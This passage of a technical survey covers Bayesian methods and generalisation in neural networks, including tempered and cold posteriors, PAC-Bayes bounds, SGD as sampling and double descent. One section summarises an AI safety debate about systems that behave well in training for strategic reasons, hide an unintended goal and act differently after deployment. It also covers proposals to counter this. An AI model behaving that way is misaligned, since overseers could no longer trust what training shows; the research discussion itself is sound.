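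Armstrong returned to the subject in 2021 in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. A more cautious rule judges each option by whichever candidate rates it lowest, which would reject the −3 option. But if one candidate's score is already very bad, a system following this rule may give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of improving that score. Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason for caution can write it into the mixture, for example as a steep penalty, and the mixture can then weigh it against other aims. He admits that he has not fully proved this, and that no mixture will help if it omits something important. For example, a system that values only economic output and human survival will give no weight to happiness.

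One commenter raised the objection that an opponent might work out which route a driver is likely to take and then lay landmines. The driver cannot average over fixed probabilities, because the probabilities depend on how she chooses. Demski had made the related point that defending against adversaries seems to require some randomness, as in quantilization, which picks at random among highly rated actions.

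If the designers know only that their proxy has some error, equally likely to lie in either direction, Armstrong shows in *All I know is Goodhart* that the errors cancel on average and the agent maximises the proxy as if it were exact. If they also know that maximising the proxy would be worse than some default policy, the errors no longer cancel and the agent behaves differently. A commenter thought this would achieve little, since the agent could find another policy that scores nearly as well on the proxy and does the same kind of damage. Armstrong agreed that one piece of information could not do much, and planned to add more.

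Neither side disputes the theorem that maximising expected utility is best when the beliefs are right. But the AI Safety Camp team pointed out that a real agent has only an estimate of the ideal beliefs, so the expected utility it maximises is also a proxy. Goodhart's law can therefore apply to expected utility too, though the team hoped that the gap between proxy and target would be smaller here.

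### When every hypothesis is wrong

It does not take a powerful optimiser or a vague goal for wrong beliefs to do damage. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed this with simulations of ordinary regression. (The journal version appeared in 2017.)

In their data, a coin toss determines how each point is generated. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the outcome is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero, so about half the points lie exactly on the correct curve, a flat line at zero. The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, each with noise of the same variance at every input. They include the correct curve, which has substantial prior weight, and are wrong only about the noise.

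Because of those easy points, the Bayesian average overfitted with 100 data points, though less than least squares did. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main simulations, the posterior moved to ever more complex models as the sample grew. When they trained the same Bayesian method only on the points for which the noise assumption was correct, it predicted very well.

No single hypothesis has small noise at zero and large noise elsewhere, but an average over many wiggly curves can imitate that pattern, because the curves can agree near zero and disagree everywhere else. The average then gives the observed outcomes a higher probability than the flat line does. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for a forecaster who only wants to assign high probability to what happens. Someone who wants a low squared error gets a bad curve, although the same posterior would serve both aims if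 the model were correct.

To fix this, they give the data less weight by raising its probability to a power η, which they call the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior. Setting η to 1 gives standard Bayes, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With η = 0.4, a hundred data points count as forty. For a single normal measurement, this is the same as dividing the noise variance by η. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a measurement of 3 with a noise variance of 1 gives a posterior mean of 1.5 under standard Bayes and 1.0 with η = 0.5. Statisticians call the result a *tempered* posterior.

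The usual Bayesian criterion does not work for choosing η, because it scores the averaged prediction, which looks better than it is. It tends to select a value close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, predicts each data point from the earlier ones and records the average loss of the individual hypotheses instead of the loss of their averaged prediction, which penalises disagreement among them. In the example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. Across the simulations, it did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

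This evidence comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to establish whether the problem occurs in real data. In a variant with one large but finite model, standard Bayes eventually recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. Theorists are still working on how to choose the power. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) analyses the values that cross-validation and other common methods select, for both correct and incorrect models.

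### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues found that neural networks seemed to need the opposite correction. They raised the whole posterior, prior included, to the power 1/T, where T is a *temperature*. Standard Bayes has T = 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the posterior, and researchers call the result a *cold* posterior. At T = 1/10 every training example counts ten times, and as T approaches zero all the weight moves to the most probable networks. (For a single normal measurement, cooling narrows the posterior but leaves its mean where it was. The predictions of a network are not linear in its weights, so cooling can change them.)

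They tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and on a text model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1 the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. For the image classifier, both accuracy and the probabilities assigned to the right answers improved markedly below T = 1/10. The improvement persisted down to T = 1/10,000, where the 50,000 training images count as 500 million. The text model did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers on Bayesian networks had often used low temperatures too, in one case because of a programming mistake.

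If Bayes' rule gives the best predictions under a correct model, either the model or the calculation must be wrong. Wenzel and colleagues checked each possibility.

- *The sampling.* Nobody can calculate a network's posterior exactly, so their samples might have come from the wrong distribution. They passed diagnostic tests, however. On small networks the method also agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate and far more expensive way of sampling. In that test Wenzel and colleagues generated the data from the prior itself, so that T = 1 had to be best, and it was.
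- *The treatment of the data.* Common training tricks, such as adding flipped and cropped copies of each image, do not correspond to any proper probability model. The effect remained after they removed such tricks from the image classifier, though they called that experiment slightly inconclusive. The text model had not used the tricks in the first place.
- *The prior.* They had given every weight a standard normal prior. Image classifiers sampled from it put nearly all images into the same few classes, which is an absurd thing to believe in advance. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. In a separate test, the effect grew with the size of the network.

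They concluded that the prior was probably involved but might not be the only cause.

Aitchison (2021) instead attributed the cold posterior effect to the data. *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* argued that curators of benchmark data sets keep the images whose labels people agree on, so the labels are cleaner than the model assumes and each one deserves more weight. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-sized networks and found little sign of the effect once they left out the altered copies of the images. Their Bayesian averages also did better than ordinary training when the test data resembled the training data. The cause of the effect is still disputed. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which the effect depends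 on the network's architecture and sometimes survives without the altered copies.

Some recent work concerns crude approximations to the posterior, a cause that Wenzel and colleagues had reason to exclude from their own experiments. The popular *mean-field* approximation treats every weight as independent of the others. Suppose the data fix the sum of two weights closely, with a variance of 0.01 along that direction, and say little about their difference, which has a variance of 1. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of about 0.02. Predictions that depend on the sum then have about twice the variance they should, and a temperature of about 0.5 corrects this. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) is about overestimates of this kind. In the example, however, cooling makes predictions that depend on the difference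 even more overconfident, because the approximation has already cut the variance along that direction from 1 to about 0.02 and cooling shrinks it further.

Cooling also helps in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian agents playing simplified Atari games did better at lower temperatures, across 50 runs at each of five settings. This is more surprising than the image results, because such an agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore, and cooling understates that uncertainty. The paper also cites a proof that tempering makes no difference to predictions under several conditions, including a large sample. An agent has very little data when it starts learning, so the proof does not apply to its early choices.

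Cooling and reducing the learning rate both depart from the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes, and both can reduce error. In the regression example, a wrong noise assumption made the posterior favour complex curves more than the data justified. In the mean-field example, the approximation left some predictions too uncertain. A developer who knows only that the model is wrong therefore cannot tell which way to adjust the posterior, and has to use held-out data to find out.

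### Bayesian networks and unfamiliar inputs

Izmailov and colleagues found that their nearly exact Bayesian networks did badly on inputs that differed from the training data, such as corrupted images. This is surprising because averaging over hypotheses ought to help most with unfamiliar inputs, where the hypotheses should disagree and the system should become less confident.

A second paper from the same year by Izmailov and others, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, suggested a mechanism. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every training photograph. The data then contain no information about the weights attached to that pixel, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random weights there. These weights don't affect the prediction while the pixel stays black, but they add noise when a user submits a grainy photograph in which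 it is not. In a linear model this noise would cancel in the average, but in a network with nonlinear layers it may not. Ordinary training with a penalty on the weights sets these ones to zero because they don't improve the fit, so the network ignores the pixel.

The network that departs from Bayesian averaging is therefore more robust here. The problem comes from the prior, which assigns fairly high probability to a large weight on an uninformative pixel, and nothing in the training photographs can correct this.

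More recent results are mixed. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested networks on inputs from regions the training data did not cover. With one common type of artificial neuron, networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were more accurate than any of the mean-field networks, but they became overconfident. With another type, the wide networks had much larger errors. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which compares nine approximate methods on scoring sleep recordings, still calls the general question unsettled. It cites large comparisons in which simple averages of separately trained networks performed well when the inputs changed. It also cites 2025 work in which modelling the posterior around each such network improved results on unfamiliar data but worsened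 them on familiar data.

Bayesian methods have done better in some narrower tasks. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) applies one to fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a small set of added weights in an existing language model. After fine-tuning on one set of science questions, the Bayesian method had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on five of six other question sets, including law and health. Its confidence estimates were also the most accurate on three of the four sets that differed most from the training questions. On questions similar to the training set, a method that estimates uncertainty only after training gave better confidence estimates.

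Recognising an unfamiliar input is easier than answering correctly about it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared five Bayesian and four non-Bayesian scores for flagging unfamiliar inputs. The Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts with 5,000 training images or fewer. One would expect this with small samples, because many different networks still fit the data.

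Another response is to change the prior, much as Armstrong would write a reason for caution into the mixture. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, use a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the new inputs, which makes the system less certain about inputs far from the training data. They train the system on many small samples of the training set, whose chance differences imitate changes in the inputs. The method substantially improved uncertainty estimates on simulated and real data. Its success depends on how well the samples imitate the change the system later meets. If nearly all the insects in the training photographs sit on leaves, few samples will contain anything like a cockroach on a kitchen floor.

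## Sampling one hypothesis instead of choosing the best

Averaging over a posterior takes a lot of computation for large networks, because every prediction means running many of them. It takes less computation to draw one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and use only that one. Statisticians call this the *Gibbs predictor*. If the posterior is right, a random draw predicts worse than the average. But theorists can often prove more about random draws than about a single best fit, and some researchers think ordinary training already amounts to roughly this kind of draw.

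### What a random draw costs

Suppose the posterior for some quantity has mean m and variance v. If the posterior is right, the unknown truth θ behaves like one draw from it, and the Gibbs predictor reports a second, independent draw θ′. Reporting m has an expected squared error of v. The draw's expected squared error is

E(θ′ − θ)² = E(θ′ − m)² + E(θ − m)² = v + v = 2v

The cross term vanishes because the two draws are independent and both have mean m. A random draw therefore has exactly twice the squared error of the average.

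A random draw can still have a lower error than the raw measurement, which is the best fit to the data. In the earlier normal model, with variance τ² in the true values and σ² in the noise, the draw's error is 2v, where v = τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²). This is below the raw measurement's error of σ² whenever τ² is below σ². With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the average has an error of 0.8, the draw 1.6 and the raw measurement 4. With τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, the draw does worse than the raw measurement, because the first two errors are unchanged but the raw measurement's falls to 1.

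Sampling one hypothesis also raises the error rate on yes/no questions, compared with a weighted vote. Suppose 80% of the posterior weight is on hypotheses under which a photograph shows an insect. A weighted vote answers "insect" and is wrong 20% of the time. A single hypothesis sampled from the posterior is wrong 32% of the time: 16% from answering "insect" when there is none (0.8 × 0.2) and 16% from answering "no insect" when there is one (0.2 × 0.8).

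A hypothesis drawn from the posterior can also be wrong less often than the most probable hypothesis. In the earlier example with posterior weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, the draw is wrong 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, compared with 60% for the most probable hypothesis and 40% for the vote.

These figures assume that the posterior is right. Even if it is badly wrong, the vote's error rate is at most twice that of a random draw. Whenever the vote gives a wrong answer, at least half the weight is on that answer, so a random draw has at least a 50% chance of giving it too. Doubling any upper bound on the draw's error rate therefore gives an upper bound on the vote's.

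### A guarantee for random draws

*PAC-Bayes bounds* provide such guarantees. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) David McAllester proved early versions in the late 1990s. They involve two distributions over hypotheses: P, which the developers fix before seeing the data, and Q, which they may choose afterwards. Let R(Q) be the average error rate on new cases of hypotheses drawn from Q, and r(Q) their average error rate on the n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, every Q satisfies

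R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

The *KL divergence*, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and it measures in nats how much Q differs from P. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(2√n/δ) is about 8.3, so the square-root term, which acts as a penalty, is about 0.16 when the KL divergence is 500 nats and 0.05 when it is 50.

The proof starts with a single hypothesis fixed in advance. Its error on the sample is usually close to its true error, and the average of exp(2n(R − r)²) over all possible samples is at most 2√n. Because P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P for the actual sample then exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. To move from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that, for any function f, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f)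 under P. Choosing f = 2n(R − r)² and rearranging gives the bound.

The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the training data, but it does not require realizability. A poor choice of P makes the KL divergence large and the bound weak, but not false.

The bound can be better for a spread-out Q than for one exact optimum because greater precision increases the divergence of Q from P. For example, a hypothetical network might have 36 weights, with P uniform over a fixed range for each. If Q puts all its probability on one exact setting, the divergence is infinite, since a continuous P gives any single point zero probability. Specifying each weight of the optimum to one part in a million of its range adds ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats per weight, or 497 in total. Letting each weight fall anywhere within a quarter of its range adds ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats per weight, or 50 in total.

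Suppose the precise network makes no mistakes on the 10,000 examples, while the loosely specified ones average 1% error. The bound guarantees an error of at most 16% for the precise network and about 6% for a random draw from the loose ones. A sharper bound, which helps most when the training error is near zero, lowers these limits to about 5% and 2.5%. The precise network may still be more accurate, since these figures are only upper limits.

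### The Gibbs distribution

A version of the bound without the square root shows which Q has the best guarantee. For any positive number β fixed in advance, and again with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β + ln(1/δ)/β + β/8n

Only the first two terms depend on Q. To minimise their sum, define a new distribution

G(h) = P(h) × exp(−β r(h)) / Z

where r(h) is the training error of hypothesis h and Z makes the weights add up to one. Substituting G into the definition of KL divergence gives

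KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) + β r(Q) + ln Z

and therefore

r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β = (KL(Q‖G) − ln Z)/β

Z does not depend on Q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The exact optimum of this bound is therefore Q = G, known as the *Gibbs distribution*, even though a hypothesis drawn from G usually does not achieve the lowest possible training error.

G has the same form as a Bayesian posterior. At β = 0, G equals P, and as β grows, G puts more weight on the hypotheses that fit the training data best. If r is the average negative log-probability of the training labels, β = n gives the ordinary posterior and a smaller β gives a tempered one. The bound above assumes losses between 0 and 1, so it does not cover this choice of r without further conditions.

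In the 36-weight example, a divergence of 50 nats makes the bound tightest at a β of about 2,060. Each extra mistake on the sample then makes a network about 19% less likely to be drawn. The precise optimum has a prior probability of e^−497. The loose region has a prior probability of e^−50, and its mistakes on 1% of the sample reduce that by at most a factor of e^20.6, so nearly every draw comes from the loose region. The precise optimum's perfect fit would outweigh its lower prior probability only if β were above roughly 45,000.

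*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that a single posterior sample often has a lower test error than the network with the lowest training cost because samples come mostly from minima surrounded by a lot of posterior probability. This happens only when the posterior is irregular, since a random draw from a normal distribution does worse than the peak.

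### Minibatch noise

Sampling exactly from the posterior of a large network is impractical. But ordinary training is already random, because it starts from random weights and each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size. Training moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and with suitable settings the distribution of parameter values it visits approximates the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective* compares SGD with Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that follows the gradient and adds random noise at each step. The two would match if SGD's noise were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training. In real networks the noise varies with direction enough to change how training behaves near an optimum.

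Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested whether networks need the noise from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to generalise. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed every step from all 50,000 training images. It reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. That run still used random alterations of the images, but accuracy stayed above 95% when they removed those too.

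Geiping and colleagues needed more training steps, strict limits on gradient size at each step, and explicit penalties to get this result with full-batch training. With default settings, it produced networks that neither fitted nor generalised well.

Earlier theory had suggested what kind of penalty could replace the noise. To a good approximation, SGD minimises the training loss plus a quarter of the step size times the average squared gradient of the batches. That average has two parts:

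average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + average of ‖g_B − g‖²

Here g_B is the gradient on one batch and g is the gradient on the full data. Full-batch training has the first part of the penalty but lacks the second, which measures how much the gradients differ between batches. If two batches have gradients of +3 and −3, the full gradient is zero and full-batch training stops changing the weights. The average squared batch gradient is still 9, so SGD tends to drift towards weights where the batch gradients are similar.

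Minibatch noise can help networks generalise through a bias that developers can largely reproduce without the noise. This weakens the view that networks generalise because minibatch noise samples the posterior. Training might still be a form of sampling in which the randomness comes from the initial weights.

### Trained networks compared with random ones

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that account directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They defined the posterior as the distribution of networks with random weights, restricted to those that classify every training example correctly. They then asked whether SGD arrives at each possible classifier about as often as sampling from this posterior would.

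In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Each network started from random weights and stopped training as soon as it fitted the training set. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, different functions. The researchers counted how often each function appeared. They could not sample the posterior by brute force, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

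For the most common functions, the probabilities under SGD and the posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the total probability under both methods. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement when they used other optimisers, network types and data sets. They conclude that the networks' preference for functions that generalise comes mainly from how random weights translate into functions, and less from the optimiser. On a small data set of radar measurements, the optimiser had a slightly lower error than the posterior (4.59% against 5.41%).

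Training that stops at the first exact fit may reach only the edge of the region of exact fits, while random sampling also covers the interior. This difference matters little in high dimensions, because almost all the volume is near the edge. For a ball in 1,000 dimensions, less than 0.01% of the volume lies more than 1% of the radius below the surface. Mingard and colleagues also trained with one optimiser for 64 more passes through the data after the first exact fit, and the correlation remained.

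Still, the agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Both methods misclassified fewer than two of the 100 test images on average, and some images were much harder than others. Any two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same images will produce many of the same functions. The posterior was also an approximation. Wenzel and colleagues sampled networks of finite width and found larger differences from ordinary training (the cold posterior effect).

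A cruder experiment avoids approximating the posterior. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly. They call this guess-and-check. It finds some exact fits more often than others only because those fits have more volume, meaning that more weight settings produce them. The *volume hypothesis* is that exact fits that generalise well take up much more volume than those that generalise badly.

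The method is extremely slow. A network that labelled at random would fit 16 two-class examples once in about 65,000 tries, and 32 examples once in about 4 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes and a small network, LeNet, with over 10,000 parameters. They tested it on 10,000 images. LeNet can fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify the test images, so an exact fit does not guarantee that it will generalise.

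The random networks classified new images about as accurately as networks trained with SGD, but only when Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training losses, calculated after rescaling the weights. They say SGD would otherwise have looked far better, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher losses. Accuracy was also similar when they tried larger training sets with two search methods that use no gradients. They point out that these searches do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because they do not draw networks at random.

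Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with comparing SGD to guess-and-check, because the result depends on the size of SGD's starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

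Large starting weights make a network's outputs large, so its loss is tiny as soon as it classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish and training effectively stops, while some training images are still barely on the right side of the decision boundary. Guess-and-check does not have this problem, because rescaling a whole layer of these networks leaves their classifications unchanged. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training images perfectly. Further training improved these networks' accuracy on new images in almost every case.

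Guess-and-check networks were wrong on 17.2% of new images, while well-initialised SGD was wrong on only 3.7%. Picking a network at random does not seem to explain the gap. If random weights were the right prior for this task, a vote among guess-and-check networks would still be wrong at least 8.6% of the time, half the rate of a single network, and no method could beat the vote on average. One pair of digits cannot settle a claim about averages, but the gap suggests that SGD contributes something useful that the random weights lack.

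Mingard and colleagues found a much smaller difference between SGD and random networks, perhaps because the choice among exact fits matters less with 10,000 examples than with 16. They also stopped training at the first exact fit in their main experiment, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data.

### Why random exact fits can generalise

The probability p that a random network fits all n training examples also indicates how well the networks that fit should generalise. A network with a true error rate above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). Among the networks that fit, the share with an error rate above ε is therefore roughly at most e^(−εn)/p, which is small once ε is well above ln(1/p)/n. Since ln(1/p) is also the KL divergence between the networks that fit and all random networks, this is a PAC-Bayes bound for exact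 fits.

Random labelling gives p = 2^−n and so an error bound of ln 2, or 69%, which is useless for a two-class problem. For the bound to be useful, p must fall more slowly than 2^−n as the number of examples grows.

Peleg and Hein's measurements fit this pattern. Widening the networks barely changed the chance that a guess succeeded or the accuracy of successful guesses, while adding layers lowered both. SGD did improve with width, so they attribute that improvement to the optimiser. With more layers, SGD got worse or stayed the same, much as guess-and-check did, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because their training sets were tiny.

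*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simpler model in which the "network" is a product of matrices. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the product gets longer. Depth therefore has the opposite effect to the one Peleg and Hein found with images, and whether random exact fits generalise seems to depend on both the architecture and the task.

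Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that a randomly chosen network that fits the data exactly will generalise if a small network can explain the data. Suppose a network of width w is enough, and the developers use one of width W. The large network can contain a copy of the small one in w of its neurons per layer. The spare neurons must not affect the copy, which restricts about w × W weights in each layer to a small range. The other weights can take any value, because they only affect the spare neurons. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, only about 1% of the weights are constrained, so copies of the small network fill far more of the weight space than a count of all the weights would suggest.

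For a small network of depth d inside a large one of depth D, their bound on the error is proportional to wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The error is the chance that a prediction misses the true value by more than a set tolerance. Earlier proofs of this kind for deep networks restricted the weights to a discrete set of values. The bound is still weak for realistic sizes. With the widths above and a depth of 5 for both networks, wdWD is 250,000, so the bound is uninformative unless there are many more examples than that. No one can run the method on a network of that size either.

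Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the training labels, which the random network must then fit. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupt, the bound on the error becomes proportional to Wε when n and the depth are large enough. In the insect example, 2% of the labels were guesses, so Wε reaches 1 at a width of 50. Even without the hidden factors, the bound would not limit the error of wider networks.

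### What a sampled network would want

The idea of training as a random draw also appears in a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers use a *counting argument* to argue that training is likely to produce a system with an unintended goal. They say a capable system could behave well in training while having almost any goal, for instance because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal later, and that few of these possible goals are the intended ones.

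Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would wrongly predict overfitting. Almost all functions that fit a training set give arbitrary answers elsewhere, so a method that picked evenly among them would fail on new cases. That prediction fails badly on Mingard and colleagues' digits. More than half of the 10^30 ways to label their 100 test images contain between 47 and 53 mistakes. Only about one in 10^25 contains three or fewer, yet trained networks averaged fewer than two.

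Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who defends a version of the counting argument, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or parameter settings that produce each function. Simple functions have far more of these, so counting them predicts generalisation, as Madhow and Wang's theorem does for networks that a smaller network can match.

This reply answers the objection about overfitting, but it also makes the number of unintended goals much less important. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight. A million unintended goals, each 20 bits more complex than the intended one, then have about the same total weight as the intended goal alone. The argument therefore works only if some unintended goals are nearly as simple as the intended one, or simpler. Experiments on digits cannot show whether such goals exist, because they compare networks only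 on images from the same source as the training data.

Hubinger has argued, using a toy model, that a system that behaves well for strategic reasons can be simpler than one that behaves well because it shares its designers' aims. The strategic system can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, while the other has to represent its designers' aims in full.

He set this out in a debate about a proposal that Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, published in 2021. Cohen's system imitates a person. It keeps several hypotheses with high posterior weight, acts when they agree, and otherwise asks the person what to do. If the true hypothesis is among them, any action the system takes is consistent with it.

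Suppose a hypothesis with an unintended goal has 60% of the posterior weight and one with the intended goal has 40%. Choosing the most probable hypothesis always selects the unintended goal, while a single random draw selects it 60% of the time. Ten independent draws would all miss the intended hypothesis only 0.6% of the time, so a system that required all ten to agree would nearly always be safe. If the intended hypothesis had only 1% of the weight, all ten draws would miss it 90% of the time.

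Hubinger doubted that this protection carries over to neural networks. He thought SGD was closer to choosing the single most probable hypothesis than to representing the whole posterior. If so, the weight on the intended system doesn't help when a deceptive system is more probable. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, answered that any effective learning method has to approximate Bayesian inference, and that training from several random starting points might supply the other hypotheses. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike.

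Mingard and colleagues' results give each of them some support. Repeated training found different functions roughly in proportion to their posterior weight, as Kosoy's suggestion requires. But a few dozen functions accounted for 90% of a million runs, so a handful of runs would miss most of the rarer ones.

Kosoy also suggested training a predictor on artificial environments drawn from a broad prior, and rewarding it for asking whenever it was unsure. If the real world were another draw from that prior, the predictor could not tell training from deployment, so it could not behave differently after release. Hubinger thought that any competitive system could tell, for example because text from the internet would reveal the date. Kosoy replied that Hubinger's real objection was then to realizability, and applied equally to Cohen's proposal. Hubinger agreed that realizability, as Kosoy defined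 it, was the problem, and he doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

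## Networks that fit their training data exactly

Ridge regression, early stopping and tempered posteriors all give up some fit to the training data. Mingard and colleagues' networks fitted their training data exactly and still misclassified only about 2% of new images. Researchers call an exact fit to every training example, noise included, *interpolation*. Networks that interpolate and still do well on new cases are the main evidence against the claim that a system has to depart from its training objective to generalise.

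### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing the label of each of its 50,000 training images with a random one of the ten classes. They used the same networks and optimiser settings as for the real labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on new images, no better than guessing. With the real labels and no explicit regularisation, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but scored 85.75% on new images.

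Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error using the *capacity* of the model class, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. The same network was trained on real labels and on random ones, so the same bound applies to both runs. The gap was about 90 percentage points with random labels, so the bound must be at least that large, which is too loose to be useful for the real labels.

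Regularisation helped less than the classical view suggests. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression) together raised accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. Cropping alone gave 89.31% and weight decay alone 86.03%, so nearly all the gain came from cropping.

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, regularisation mattered more. A larger Inception network scored 77.84% with all its regularisers and 59.80% with none. The unregularised network had peaked at 63.16% during training, so stopping early might have gained about 3 points. Zhang and colleagues call this gain only potential because they used the same images to find the peak and to score the network. They conclude that regularisers improve generalisation but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason for it.

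### Double descent

In the textbook picture, test error falls as a model grows, then rises once the model can fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models. They trained a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits, keeping the first layer fixed at random values and adjusting only the output weights. When several sets of output weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

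As random features were added, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, just enough for the model to fit every training digit. At the peak it could not classify new digits at all. With more features the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this shape *double descent*. Ordinary two-layer networks trained on 4,000 digits gave a similar curve, with the peak near 40,000 parameters (one for each combination of example and class), or about 50 hidden neurons.

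At the peak there is essentially one exact fit, and its weights must be as large as fitting the noise requires. A larger model has many exact fits, including some with much smaller weights. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000, the rescaled size of the weights fell from 695 to 159 and the curve became smoother. Sohl-Dickstein's three models of ten points followed the same pattern. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how complicated a model's predictions are. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured complexity on new inputs instead and found that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions.

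*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same shape in modern deep networks. Its main experiment varied the width of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise and trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

Nakkiran and colleagues defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. They conjectured that raising this number helps when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may do harm when the two are close. Widening a network or training it for longer raises this number. Extra data can hurt because it can bring a network that was past the peak in test error back to it. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) again reported a second fall in test error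 during training, with 20% of the labels wrong, but only in networks wide enough to fit the data. Narrower networks had not recovered after 4,000 passes through the data.

According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the peak in test error appears when developers use neither early stopping nor regularisation. Departing from the exact fit therefore prevents a large error near the peak, although networks far beyond it can fit their training data exactly and still generalise well without either technique.

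### How gradient descent picks one exact fit

A model with more weights than training examples usually has infinitely many exact fits. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (2, 1) and the label 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5). For a new case with inputs (1, 1), these three predict 3, 4 and 5. All three have zero training error, so we can't use training error to choose between them.

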